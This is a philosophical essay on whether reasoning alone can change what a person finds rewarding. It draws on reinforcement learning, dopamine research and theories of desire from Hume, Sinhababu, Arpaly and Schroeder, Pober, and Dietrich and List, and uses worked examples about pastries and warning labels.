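# Can deliberation alone change what counts as a reward?

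## What reward, value and deliberation mean

Someone in a bakery reads on a label that a doughnut contains far more sugar than she had guessed, and she wants it less. She hasn't tasted it, only read and thought about it. She may now expect worse consequences from eating it, or she may see it as a lump of fat rather than a treat. Or the taste itself may have become worth less to her, so that she would get less out of eating the doughnut even if she forgot about the label. People often fail to distinguish these possibilities when they talk of reasoning themselves out of a desire. If the taste became worth less to her, that would be a change in what counts as a reward, but a new fear of the consequences would not.

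Reinforcement learning, a theory shared by psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists, gives a reason to doubt that deliberation can change what counts as a reward. In the theory's usual form, an agent starts with a way of marking outcomes as good or bad and learns everything else from there. Reasoning could then change what the agent expects and does without changing how it marks outcomes. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold a related view, that beliefs can guide people towards what they basically want but cannot determine what that is.

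### Reward signals and reward rules

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the theory to Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats solve puzzles and proposed the law of effect, under which animals repeat actions that lead to pleasant results and drop actions that lead to unpleasant ones. In the 1980s computer scientists turned this into a formal problem. An agent, which may be an animal or a program, takes an action in some situation, then enters a new situation and receives a number, the reward signal. Its task is to maximize the total of these numbers over the long run. At the start it doesn't know which actions will achieve that, so it has to find out by trying.

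The reward function, or reward rule, is the standing mapping from outcomes, as the agent represents them, to momentary reward signals. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) illustrates it with someone in a kitchen who believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. That belief belongs to the transition function, the agent's map of what leads to what. The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, say 0 to the fridge and 10 to the chocolate, so opening the fridge is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now suppose she remembers that her flatmate was up late last night and may have eaten the chocolate, so she lowers the probability to 0.2. Opening the fridge is now worth 2 and she walks out of the kitchen, but the reward assigned to chocolate is still 10. Much of what looks like a change of desire may likewise be a change in belief about what an action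 will lead to.

In a program, a researcher writes in the reward numbers to specify what the program is to achieve. Animals have no such researcher. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, discusses what Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward, which is that nothing outside a brain awards it points the way a video game does. An apple supplies a taste, and something inside the brain has to turn the taste into a reward. Evolution may have built mechanisms that do this for food and water. People may also set themselves goals, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and the brain may compute reward from how far they still are from those goals. Haas treats the two proposals as compatible and leaves open how the conversion works. How it works matters here because a reward that depends on self-set goals looks easier to change by reasoning than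 one that evolution tied to sugar.

The formalism also contains a trap. It counts as environment everything that the agent cannot change at will, sometimes including parts of the agent's own body, and it puts the source of reward on the environment's side. So within the formalism an agent cannot alter its rewards just by thinking, and this is true by definition. It settles nothing about people. (Nor does everyone accept that reward signals define what is good for an agent; a rival view treats them as evidence about value.)

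### Learned value and prediction error

Much of what an agent pursues isn't rewarding in itself. Grinding coffee beans, in Haas's example, is almost certainly no treat, but it leads to a cup of coffee, and so the agent gives it a high learned value: a stored estimate of the reward that will follow from a situation or an action. Agents revise these estimates as they go. The simplest version of temporal-difference learning, a standard method for doing so, uses this update:

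V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has entered, and V(s) and V(s′) are their stored values. The reward signal received on the way is r. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The arrow means "becomes". The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward obtained or newly expected and the reward the agent had expected.

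Suppose a rat hears a tone and then gets a piece of cheese. Let the cheese produce r = 1, set α to 0.5, and assume that nothing of value follows the cheese, so γV(s′) is 0. The tone starts with a value of 0. At the first pairing the prediction error is 1, and half of it is added to the tone's value, which rises to 0.5. At the second pairing the rat already expects 0.5, so the error is only 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. A third pairing would raise it to 0.875. With more pairings the value approaches 1, where the cheese would no longer surprise the rat and learning would stop. If the experimenter instead plays the tone without giving the cheese on the third trial, r is 0, the error is −0.75, and the tone's value drops to 0.375.

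Nothing in this calculation touches the worth of the cheese. The update takes r as given and adjusts V to fit it.

Reward and value are harder to separate than that suggests, though, because a rise in expected reward affects the update just as a reward does. Suppose a light comes on before the tone and no cheese follows. With the tone's value at 0.75 and γ at 0.9, the light's value rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34, even though r is 0 throughout. So seeing an animal learn from an event doesn't show that its reward rule marks that event as good.

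### Stored values and planning

A model-free agent relies only on stored values, which change only after it experiences the consequences of its actions. A model-based agent uses a model of its surroundings to predict what would follow an action, and works out the action's value from that prediction. This is planning, and the fridge calculation was a small example of it.

The two types of agent respond differently to new information. If a planning agent learns that somebody has poisoned the cheese, it can immediately recompute the tone's value. A model-free agent still has a stored value of 0.75 for the tone and will keep approaching until bad experiences lower that value. Human deliberation looks much more like planning, which is one reason to expect it to change choices quickly and stored values slowly, if at all. Real animals don't fit neatly into either type. Haas describes a division,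 common in the literature on humans and other animals, between a Pavlovian system that produces automatic responses, a habit-based system and a goal-directed system, all of which contribute to decisions.

### Conditioning

Much of the evidence comes from conditioning experiments. In classical conditioning, which Ivan Pavlov described, an animal learns to respond to a neutral cue that is repeatedly followed by something that matters to it, such as food. In instrumental conditioning, the animal must do something to get the outcome, such as press a lever. Extinction means presenting the cue, or allowing the action, without the outcome until the response fades. Counterconditioning pairs the cue with an outcome of the opposite kind, such as a shock instead of food.

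Rigoli notes that a response that has faded through extinction can return when the animal meets the cue in a different chamber, or after time has passed. Rigoli also reviews work on conditioned reinforcers, which are initially neutral stimuli that an animal will work for after experimenters have paired them with a reward. For example, rats will press a lever that does nothing except turn on a light, if the light used to come before food.

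Blocking, which Leon Kamin first demonstrated in rats, connects these procedures to the update rule. If a tone already predicts food completely, a rat learns little or nothing about a light that the experimenter adds to the tone. The light and the food occur close together in time, but that alone doesn't produce learning because there is no prediction error.

### What dopamine has to do with it

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported a signal very like a prediction error in macaque midbrain neurons that release dopamine. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80 per cent of the recorded neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, arrived unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and a fully expected reward left their firing unchanged. Later experiments tested causation by manipulating dopamine neurons directly. When Steinberg and colleagues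 stimulated the neurons in rats with light, the animals learned about a cue, which blocking would otherwise have prevented. Other groups briefly inhibited the neurons and produced effects like those of a negative prediction error.

On this account, dopamine corresponds to the whole bracketed term in the update, not to r, so reward rules are hard to infer from dopamine measurements. If the woman's dopamine response to a doughnut differed after she had read the label, either her expectation or the reward might have changed, and we couldn't tell which from the response alone. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) shows how inference can affect dopamine through expectation. Mice chose between two options while a hidden state of the task switched at random, and the researchers measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part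 of the brain's reward circuitry. Models in which the animal keeps updating a probabilistic belief about the hidden state matched the measurements better than models without such beliefs. Beliefs shaped the error signal, but the finding gives no reason to think that they changed what the reward was worth.

Researchers disagree about how much of the brain fits the textbook picture. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the dopamine neurons that fit it best run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. Many other dopamine neurons behave differently. Even the neurons that fit best can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and their response to a particular food drops immediately once experimenters have devalued that food. Several groups now propose that different dopamine neurons carry different value functions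 in parallel, which would allow one brain to have several reward rules.

Other results may require more than an extension. Costa, Shimbo, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, conclude that dopamine is critical to learning about events that carry no reward. If they are right, dopamine signals errors in predicting events in general, and reward is only one kind of event. It seems safest to treat a person's "reward rule" as an idealisation. She may have several such rules, or none that matches the textbook version, but we can still ask whether whatever assigns worth to outcomes in her brain stays the same when her beliefs change.

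### Basic and instrumental desires

Philosophers usually put the question in terms of desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) distinguishes intrinsic (or basic) desires, for things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental desires, for things wanted as means. A single desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry adds realizer desires, for things that would be instances of what one already wants. For example, a man who wants to be civil may want to stop himself yelling at a drunk under his window because holding back is a way of being civil, not a means to it.

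The woman in the bakery may have formed a desire to leave the doughnut alone as a means to health, or as an instance of eating sensibly (a realizer desire). It is fairly uncontroversial that reasoning can produce both kinds of desire. The dispute is over whether it can produce basic desires, and introspection is a poor guide here because a new basic desire and a new realizer desire can feel the same.

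One could identify basic desires with whatever the reward rule marks as positive. Rigoli comes close to this view by treating any outcome with a non-zero reward as an end and any outcome with zero reward as at most a means. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder bases his theory of desire on a similar idea, that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If Schroeder is right, asking whether reasoning can create a basic desire is nearly the same as asking whether it can change a reward rule.

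But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On that theory, a person could reason her way to a new end, pursue it for years, and never get a reward signal from achieving it. Critics of Schroeder's theory also find it outlandish that a creature unable to act or feel could have desires merely because it learns in the right way. So we need a theory connecting reward signals to basic desires before we can draw conclusions about basic desires from evidence about reward signals, or about reward from philosophical arguments about basic desires.

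### What "deliberation alone" excludes

Deliberation means reasoning about the content of beliefs, options and aims, without new contact with the outcome in question. The woman can read the label while deliberating, because it gives her information about the doughnut without her taking a bite.

The word "alone" rules out direct experience, drugs and training by other people, all of which can clearly change what people find rewarding. Someone who eats a doughnut when she is already full may discover that it is worth little to her in that state, but she learned this by eating, which psychologists call incentive learning. Rigoli points out that repeated use of an addictive drug alters the nervous system and, with it, the value that the user attaches to the drug. Parents who give their child cake for passing exams may end up with a child who values exam success for itself, and if so, the cake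 caused the change regardless of what the child was thinking.

The same exclusion covers indirect routes. If a man concludes that he ought to like unsweetened tea and drinks it every morning until he does, deliberation led him to choose the training, but drinking the tea changed his liking. Vivid imagination is harder to classify. Someone who, whenever she thinks of a doughnut, pictures herself being sick has no new contact with doughnuts, so her case fits the definition, even though the picture may affect her less like an argument than like conditioning, in which a shock follows a tone.

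## Five things that thinking might change

To ask whether deliberation can change what counts as a reward is to ask several questions at once, because a reward depends on several things and thinking may be able to change some of them but not others. Write the momentary reward r for an outcome o as

r = R(φ(o), g)

Here φ(o) is the outcome as the agent describes it to herself, such as a doughnut seen as a treat or as a lump of fat. Her goal at the time is g. R is the reward rule, which assigns a number to each combination of description and goal. The formula leaves out her learned values and her beliefs about what an action will lead to, because these concern the rewards she expects rather than the reward she gets when the outcome arrives. Thinking might change any of the five: her beliefs, her learned values, the description, the goal or the rule.

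Beliefs are the obvious case, as when the woman in the kitchen suspects that her flatmate has eaten the chocolate.

Planning can change learned values. Someone who hears that her favourite café has lost its cook can imagine a visit, and the café may attract her less by the time she next passes it.

Dietrich and List (2010) give an example of a change in the description in *Where do preferences come from?* Their agent chooses among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. She prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy when she attends to both properties, but prefers the sweet one when she attends only to sweetness. Dietrich and List call the properties she focuses on "motivationally salient", and they derive all her preferences from one fixed ordering of combinations: sweet and healthy is best, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then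 neither. The fixed ordering corresponds to R and the set of salient properties to φ, so her preference reverses while R stays the same.

Goals can also change what counts as a reward. A father who wants his daughter to win at chess is pleased when she checkmates him, though the same position would annoy him in a tournament.

R itself changes only if the same outcome, under the same description and goal, yields a different reward than it did before. For example, a man might think for a long time about how much he lives for applause, and then find that it no longer pleases him, even when he believes it is sincere and had been hoping for it.

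The formula assumes that reward depends on φ. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, points out that reward in standard reinforcement learning need not depend on how the agent represents the world. A brain may also compute reward from a different representation of the outcome than the one a person would put into words. Someone could call a pastry a lump of fat while the circuits that compute reward still responded only to its sweetness. Her reframing would then change what she says, and maybe what she chooses, without changing r. Whether verbal descriptions affect the reward computation is an empirical question.

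### The pastry and the warning label

Suppose eating a pastry brings a reward of 10 for its sweetness and, if it makes the eater ill, a later penalty of 12. Its expected value is 10 minus 12 times the probability of illness. Nora puts that probability at 0.1, so the pastry is worth 10 − 12 × 0.1 = 8.8 to her and she is about to buy it. Then she notices a warning label and raises her estimate to 0.9. The pastry is now worth 10 − 12 × 0.9 = −0.8, so she leaves it on the shelf.

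Ruth hasn't seen the label and still puts the probability at 0.1. But months ago she read an article about sugar and began to reflect on her sweet tooth. Suppose this reflection alone has cut the weight she gives to sweetness from 10 to 0.4. The pastry is then worth 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8 to her. Both women leave without a pastry, and the baker can't tell from their behaviour that their reasons differed.

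He could find out by telling them that the label is a misprint. Nora's probability would return to 0.1 and the pastry would be worth 8.8 to her again, while Ruth's valuation would stay at −0.8. Or he could offer each of them a boiled sweet that both know to be harmless, which would be worth 10 to Nora and 0.4 to Ruth.

Other kinds of change produce different patterns. A customer who has given up sugar until Easter may get a reward of only 0.4 from sweetness until then, and 10 again afterwards. Another customer may think of the pastry as flour and fat, so that her description no longer includes sweetness and only the −1.2 for possible illness remains.

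Thinking might change a learned value. Suppose a regular customer reads the warning label and then imagines her usual visit several times. Her stored value for the shop starts at 8.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, no discounting and an imagined pastry worth −0.8, successive temporal-difference updates lower it to 4, 1.6, 0.4 and −0.2. After these four rehearsals, she walks past the shop without thinking about it.

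| What changed | Worth now | Worth once the cause is gone | Worth of a harmless sweet in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (probability of illness 0.1 → 0.9) | −0.8 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Learned value (four imagined visits) | −0.2 | −0.2 at first | 10 |
| Description (flour and fat) | −1.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Goal (no sugar until Easter) | −0.8 | 8.8 | 0.4 |
| Reward rule (weight on sweetness 10 → 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

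A changed belief and a changed description give the same results in the last two columns. The baker can still tell them apart by asking the customer how likely she thinks the pastry is to make her ill.

### Three tests

Announcing the misprint is an example of the withdrawal test, in which someone retracts the belief or framing that caused the change and checks whether the old valuation returns. Ruth never relied on the label, so to test her, the baker would have to retract the article about sugar. If she learns that the article was a hoax and sweetness still counts for only 0.4, her new valuation no longer depends on believing the article.

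But a valuation can outlast its cause even when the reward rule stays the same. The regular customer's stored value persists until she plans the visit afresh or goes back to the shop. People may also keep half-believing something they would say they had given up.

Aronowitz suggests a subtler possibility with an imaginary woman, Masha, who was raised in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart. Yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "should I have meat or dairy?", and she still divides her days at sunset. If she had asked herself whether she wanted something spicy, she might have chosen a different meal. Aronowitz argues that some of Masha's old values survive in the way she divides up her possibilities, and that in creatures with limited powers of calculation such divisions are part of valuing and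 don't merely reflect it.

In the formula's terms, part of Masha's φ remains after the beliefs that produced it are gone. Someone who ran only the withdrawal test on her might wrongly attribute the lasting effect to her reward rule. Masha is invented, so her case shows only that this could happen, not how often it does.

A return to the old valuation isn't conclusive either. The label may have lowered the reward Nora gets from sweetness, and the news of the misprint may have raised it again. The baker can check this by offering her the harmless sweet while she still believes the label. If it is worth 10 to her, her general liking for sweetness hasn't changed.

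That is the transfer test, which checks whether a changed valuation carries over to new cases that the belief or framing does not cover. Such cases are hard to find. Because her goal covers everything sugary, the customer who has given up sugar until Easter will refuse the sweet just as Ruth does, and a tester would have to wait until Easter to tell them apart. Nora may have come to distrust everything in the shop, so her sweet should come from somewhere else. If a change doesn't transfer, the rule may still have changed, but only for pastries.

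Neither test shows whether someone wants a thing for its own sake. The devaluation test addresses this by spoiling what an outcome leads to and checking whether the agent still seeks the outcome. Suppose the baker gives a stamp with each purchase, and ten stamps buy a coffee. A customer who wants the stamps only for the coffee should lose interest in them if an illness puts her off coffee. If she still collects them, she may have come to want them for their own sake.

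Habit is a rival explanation here as well. Rigoli notes that animals keep performing an action after devaluation if they have had long training in it, but not if the training was short. Having the customer do something new helps rule out habit. If the baker moves his stamps to a phone app she has never used, and she takes the trouble to learn it, habit can't be the reason. She might still want the stamps as a means to something else she values, such as staying on good terms with the baker.

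Even if she now values the stamps for their own sake, a hundred pleasant cups of coffee might have caused this, just as cake might lead someone to value exam success for its own sake. To attribute the change to deliberation, an experimenter would have to keep her away from stamps and coffee while she thought about them, and compare her with someone who also stayed away but didn't think about them.

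### Whether the distinction is trivial

A sceptic might object that these distinctions depend on where one draws the line between a reward rule and its inputs. Ruth was supposed to be the clear case of a changed reward rule. But let w be the weight she gives to sweetness, and define a wider rule, R*, on which the pastry is worth w minus 12 times the probability of illness. Then R* hasn't changed, and only its input w has fallen, from 10 to 0.4.

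We can do this with any change by adding whatever differs in the agent before and after to the list of inputs, so that the wider rule stays constant. If we instead count the goal as part of the rule, the father acquires a new reward rule whenever he sits down to play chess with his daughter. So we can make either "the reward rule never changes" or "the reward rule changes all the time" true by definition.

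In *De Gustibus*, the economists Stigler and Becker propose a research strategy of explaining behaviour by assuming that preferences are stable. They claim that no other approach has comparable generality and power. In their account of heroin addiction, the addict's taste for euphoria stays constant, but the addict takes more of the drug because past use has made euphoria harder to produce.

*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares this approach, which explains every change of preference by new information, with two looser ones. The first also allows the agent's prior beliefs to change, and the second allows her fundamental desires to change as well. Since the loosest model can represent everything the strictest can, the case for fixed tastes has to rest on simplicity. That case weakens if keeping tastes fixed requires attributing complicated or far-fetched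 beliefs to the agent.

Dietrich and List argue that new information can't account for every change. A standard Bayesian learner must have assigned some probability in advance to every outcome that later matters to her, so she could never begin to care about something that hadn't occurred to her. She would also have no reason to protect herself against her own future preferences. Yet a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he predicts that inside, the tempting properties of wine would become salient and he would want to drink. He presumably already knows what wine is like, so he isn't protecting himself against information.

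They add that learning rules out possibilities, so many changes of preference should be irreversible, yet people's preferences switch back and forth as their surroundings change. This seems to me the weaker point, because a learner who never becomes certain can keep changing her mind, as Nora does when her probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 and back. But Nora needs new evidence each time, and it is hard to see what new evidence the man would get each time he walked into the bar.

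So observation could contradict the claim that all changes of preference are changes of belief. It is much harder to refute the claim that they are all changes in how the agent perceives her options. Dietrich and List restate their own theory in this form. They add a function, much like φ, that takes each real option to the option as the agent perceives it in a given context, and they give her stable preferences over the perceived options. For example, someone who perceives a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them until she learns to tell them apart. Both versions of the theory predict the same choices, and Dietrich and List suggest that psychology may have to decide between them.

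This affects how we would describe quite large changes in a person. Dietrich and List apply their model to a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose a player's rule is to add up all the payoffs that are salient to him. If only his own payoff is salient, he does better by defecting, getting 3 rather than 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. If both payoffs are salient, he does better by cooperating, since the total is 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 3 rather than 2 if the other defects. In this model, a man who moves from defecting to cooperating in this way has kept his reward rule and changed only his φ, though most people would say he had acquired new values.

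We can't tell from his choices which description is right. In Dietrich and List's *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), each option has a position on several dimensions, such as a wine's sweetness, price and acidity. The agent assigns a value to each position, and her utility for an option is the sum of its values on the dimensions that are salient to her. If acidity stops being salient, it drops out of the sum, which is a change of φ. Her preferences and purchases would be the same if acidity stayed salient and she came to value every degree of it at zero, which would be a change of R.

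Dietrich and List allow two interpretations of their theory. One can treat the salient dimensions as whichever ones make the theory fit the agent's choices, but then the line between φ and R is arbitrary. Or one can treat salience as a psychological fact about how she perceives, imagines or thinks of the options, which a researcher could establish separately from her choices. The theory is then testable. Even a weak independent constraint gives it some content. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, the agent can sort her options into at most eight groups (2 × 2 × 2) and must be indifferent between the options within each group.

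By the same condition, I think the boundary between a rule and its inputs is meaningful when we can detect or alter the input independently of the valuation it is meant to explain. The boundary is arbitrary if the supposed input is only a name for whatever changed, as w was in the sceptic's account of Ruth. Nora's probability meets the condition because the baker can ask her for it, offer her a bet on it, or change it by correcting the label. A goal meets it if an instruction can switch the goal on and off.

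The change in the prisoner's dilemma player could be in salience or in his reward rule. If a reminder of the other player's payoff makes him cooperate and a distraction makes him defect again, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to salience. But suppose he used to defect while fully aware of how much it reduced the other player's payoff, and a year later he cooperates with no more awareness than before. Insisting that his perception must have changed would then explain nothing, and it would be better to say that his reward rule had changed.

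Facts about mechanism can fix the boundary too. Suppose that one set of circuits in Ruth's brain determined how much reward sweetness produces, that another represented the risk of illness, and that a drug could alter either without the other. The distinction between rule and belief would then correspond to a physical difference. (In a program, an engineer can sometimes find the boundary by reading the code, though a change in the program's model of the world may still alter what its reward rule responds to.)

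Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose Ruth's w has stayed at 0.4 for twenty years, through many changes of goal, and applies to every sweet thing she meets, but would return to 10 as soon as she stopped believing that pleasure in sweetness is childish. I would call this a long-lived effect of a belief, not a change in her reward rule, because the valuation still depends on a belief that an argument could remove. If she had lost the belief and w had stayed at 0.4, and neither habit nor her remaining goals explained it, then her reward rule would have changed.

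## The argument that reasoning cannot create basic desires

Ruth, who got less reward from sweetness after reflecting on her sweet tooth, is imaginary, and many philosophers would deny that a real person could do the same. Their argument goes back to David Hume, who claimed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Hume imagines wanting a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent. If you convince him that it doesn't, his longing stops. But this works only because he already wanted something that tastes good, a desire that no argument gave him. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions", and he counted desires among the passions.

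Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, discusses two arguments Hume gives for the claim that reasoning cannot create basic desires. In one, Hume divides reasoning into demonstration, as in mathematics, which traces relations between ideas, and probable reasoning, by which we learn what causes what. He argues that neither supplies an impulse to act, though probable reasoning can direct an existing impulse towards the means of satisfying it. As Sinhababu says, this is unlikely to convince anyone who believes that there is a third kind, practical reasoning, and that it can produce a new motive.

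Hume's other argument is better. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be true or false, and reasoning works by discovering what is true. According to Hume, a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can no more be false than a man's thirst or height can, and reasoning cannot correct it.

One reply is that a desire does represent its object as good. Sinhababu objects that this view can't explain mixed feelings. He might want to have dinner with his girlfriend's parents because he would like to meet them, and also want not to because the idea makes him nervous. Both desires can survive reflection, but if he believed both that going was good and that it wasn't, reflection would usually remove one of the beliefs. However, someone who thinks desires represent value can say without contradiction that the dinner is good in one way and bad in another. Sinhababu also concedes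 that reason might affect states that can't be true or false, so Hume's argument doesn't refute Hume's opponents, although it leaves them something to explain.

### What the Humean principle allows

Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009) states the claim more exactly: reasoning can end in a changed desire only if a desire was among its premises. The woman in the bakery wants to stay healthy, so she can reason from that desire and the information on the label to a desire to leave the doughnut alone. If she didn't care about her health, or about anything else the sugar might affect, she couldn't reach that conclusion from the label.

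The principle covers only desires that change as the conclusion of reasoning, so it doesn't exclude other effects of thinking. Richard Brandt, for example, proposed that repeated vivid thought about the facts can extinguish a desire. The principle also allows reasoning to produce a new basic desire, as long as some other desire was among the premises. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sinhababu's later book *Humean Nature* defends the stronger view that believing or reasoning alone can't change intrinsic desires at all, and that more laborious methods often fail too.

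Stephen Darwall offers a well-known counterexample. Roberta leads a sheltered life until she sees a film about the hardships of textile workers. She decides that their suffering is a reason to help and joins a boycott. Darwall sees no need to suppose she had a relevant desire beforehand.

Sinhababu's reply relies on the effects desires have besides motivating action. On his account, someone who desires a thing feels pleasure when it becomes more likely or when she pictures it vividly, and displeasure when it becomes less likely or when she pictures its absence. Her attention is also drawn to whatever she associates with the thing she desires. If Roberta was already averse to people suffering, the film should distress her before she concludes anything about what to do, whereas if her reasoning created the desire, the distress should come afterwards.

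An earlier desire should show itself in pleasure, displeasure and attention, which someone could look for without assuming that the Humean theory is true. This answers the complaint that a Humean can always invent an earlier desire to save the theory. Looking for these signs isn't a perfect check, since Roberta's distress might be a sympathetic reflex and not a sign of any desire.

In another example, a teacher has promised to return his students' papers in the morning. When friends invite him to a party, he stays in to mark, saying that he is doing what he has to do and not what he wants to do. Sinhababu explains this choice by an aversion to breaking the promise, although the teacher seems to be moved by a belief about duty without a desire. Aversions produce anxiety and relief, while positive desires produce disappointment and delight, and the teacher feels anxiety when he imagines facing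 his students empty-handed. Aversions are already needed to explain why people move away from bees, so Sinhababu thinks it simpler not to add a separate motive of duty.

The theory's simplicity is only modest evidence for it. Sinhababu wrote in his dissertation that he had found very little rigorously collected data that would confirm or refute the theory, and that he would argue from the same everyday observations as his opponents.

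### The argument from the reward system

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* (2014) develops Schroeder's idea that desires drive reward-based learning. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that, on this view, to desire something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or something it signifies, was a reward for him. He probably wants her approval for its own sake and the smile as an instance of it.

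Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part of the system that registers reward received, because a rise in expected reward can also produce a learning signal. A desire lasts even while this part is inactive, so Juan still wants approval when he is asleep.

Schroeder describes the circuitry in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). Perceptions and thoughts activate regions of the cortex, which send signals to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. It responds to only some of these signals, and its responses go to part of the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, which calculates the prediction error. The thoughts can be quite abstract. Schroeder's examples of things people may want for their own sake include not telling lies and the Montreal Canadiens winning the Stanley Cup. In the earlier formula, thought supplies the description φ(o), and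 the orbitofrontal cortex applies the reward rule R.

The theory doesn't by itself imply any limit on reasoning, but it does so if we add two premises:

1. To have a basic desire is for one's reward system to be disposed to treat something as a reward.
2. These dispositions change only through the reward system's own learning processes.
3. Inferring one thought from others is not one of those processes.
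4. So deliberation alone cannot change a basic desire.

An example from the philosopher Warren Quinn supports the first premise. Radioman turns on every radio he passes, gets no pleasure from it, and can't say why he does it. According to the common theory that a desire is a disposition to act, he wants the radios on, but this seems wrong. If someone reasoned herself into a bare disposition like his, we would hesitate to say she had acquired a new basic desire.

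The second premise is harder to defend. The learning dopamine is best known for adjusts expectations and takes the reward as given, so it can't change the reward rule. Something must be able to, though, since Schroeder calls the dispositions of the orbitofrontal cortex fairly stable but "not immutable". Pober mentions the possibility that cues that predict a reward come to be desired for their own sake. For example, a child who gets cake for exam success might come to want the success itself. But even if conditioning can change what counts as a reward, it doesn't follow that nothing else can, as the premise requires.

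The third premise is plausible. Someone who works out that her veal came from a calf may lose her appetite, because the thought activates an aversion she already had to harming young animals. Her inference changes the input to her reward system but not the system's dispositions. But deliberation can also include imagining an outcome many times, and imagined outcomes might train the reward system as real ones do. In that case the imagining would cause the change, whether or not the person's premises supported her conclusion. The argument therefore gives some reason to think that inference can't change basic desires, but less reason to think that deliberation in general can't.

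### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

The argument would be uninteresting if nothing that came from reasoning could count as a basic desire. Sinhababu tests whether anything could by imagining creatures called Angels, who are born with no desires. Whenever an Angel comes to believe that a future action would be right, it gains a motivation to do it. Before then, the Angel gets no pleasure from imagining right actions and no displeasure from imagining wrong ones, so it had no hidden desire to do what is right. Afterwards, the new state motivates action, causes pleasure and displeasure, and generally works as desires do.

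Sinhababu thinks it is natural to call the new state a desire. If it is one, some possible creatures could reason their way to desires from beliefs alone, and the Humean principle is only a claim about human beings. Evidence could also refute the reward theory, because the theory identifies desires with whatever in the brain plays the role we associate with them. If a judgement about right and wrong changed what someone's orbitofrontal cortex responds to, it would change her basic desires.

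The principle could still be made true by definition, depending on what counts as "reasoning". Suppose a woman comes to want something because she has come to believe it is right, just as an Angel does. A Humean could insist that her belief merely caused the desire, without reasoning. If he said this about every such case, no observation could count against him. In *The Mechanics and Psychology of Practical Reasoning*, King raises a related problem by asking what further conditions Sinhababu places on reasoning, and whether a theory of reasoning can avoid making claims about how people ought to reason. The principle is testable only if we can identify reasoning without relying on whether a desire was among the premises.

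### If desires are expectations of reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries some to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. He also imagines Homer, who buys a Milky Way bar, which he adored as a child. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

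If a desire is a disposition to get reward from something when one receives it, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer didn't want his Milky Way. Arpaly and Schroeder can soften this by saying that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer very much wanted the Milky Way and that Marge acquired a new desire.

Pober's main argument is about timing. Desires move people to get things, so they must be active before people have those things. The part of the reward system that registers received reward responds too late. The part that computes expected reward responds at the first sign that a reward is coming, such as the light a monkey sees before it gets juice. Pober concludes that a person's desire for something is their reward system's prediction that it will be rewarding.

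A defender of the original theory could say that the expectation is an effect of the desire, trained by past rewards. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves object that predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober answers that a prediction and a desire can have the same content but differ in what we should do about it. If I believe it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and wake to grey skies, I should give up the belief, but if I desire sun and have a machine that controls the weather, I should use the machine.

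The theories differ on addiction. On Pober's reading of the neuroscience, addictive drugs make the reward system consistently expect more reward than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder infer that part of an addict's motivation doesn't come from his desires, and that he is less to blame for acting on it. If Pober's theory is right, the inflated expectation is the desire, and their argument fails. That result follows from his theory, so it gives no independent reason to accept the theory. Pober notes that he has translated findings by Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson into a framework that they reject.

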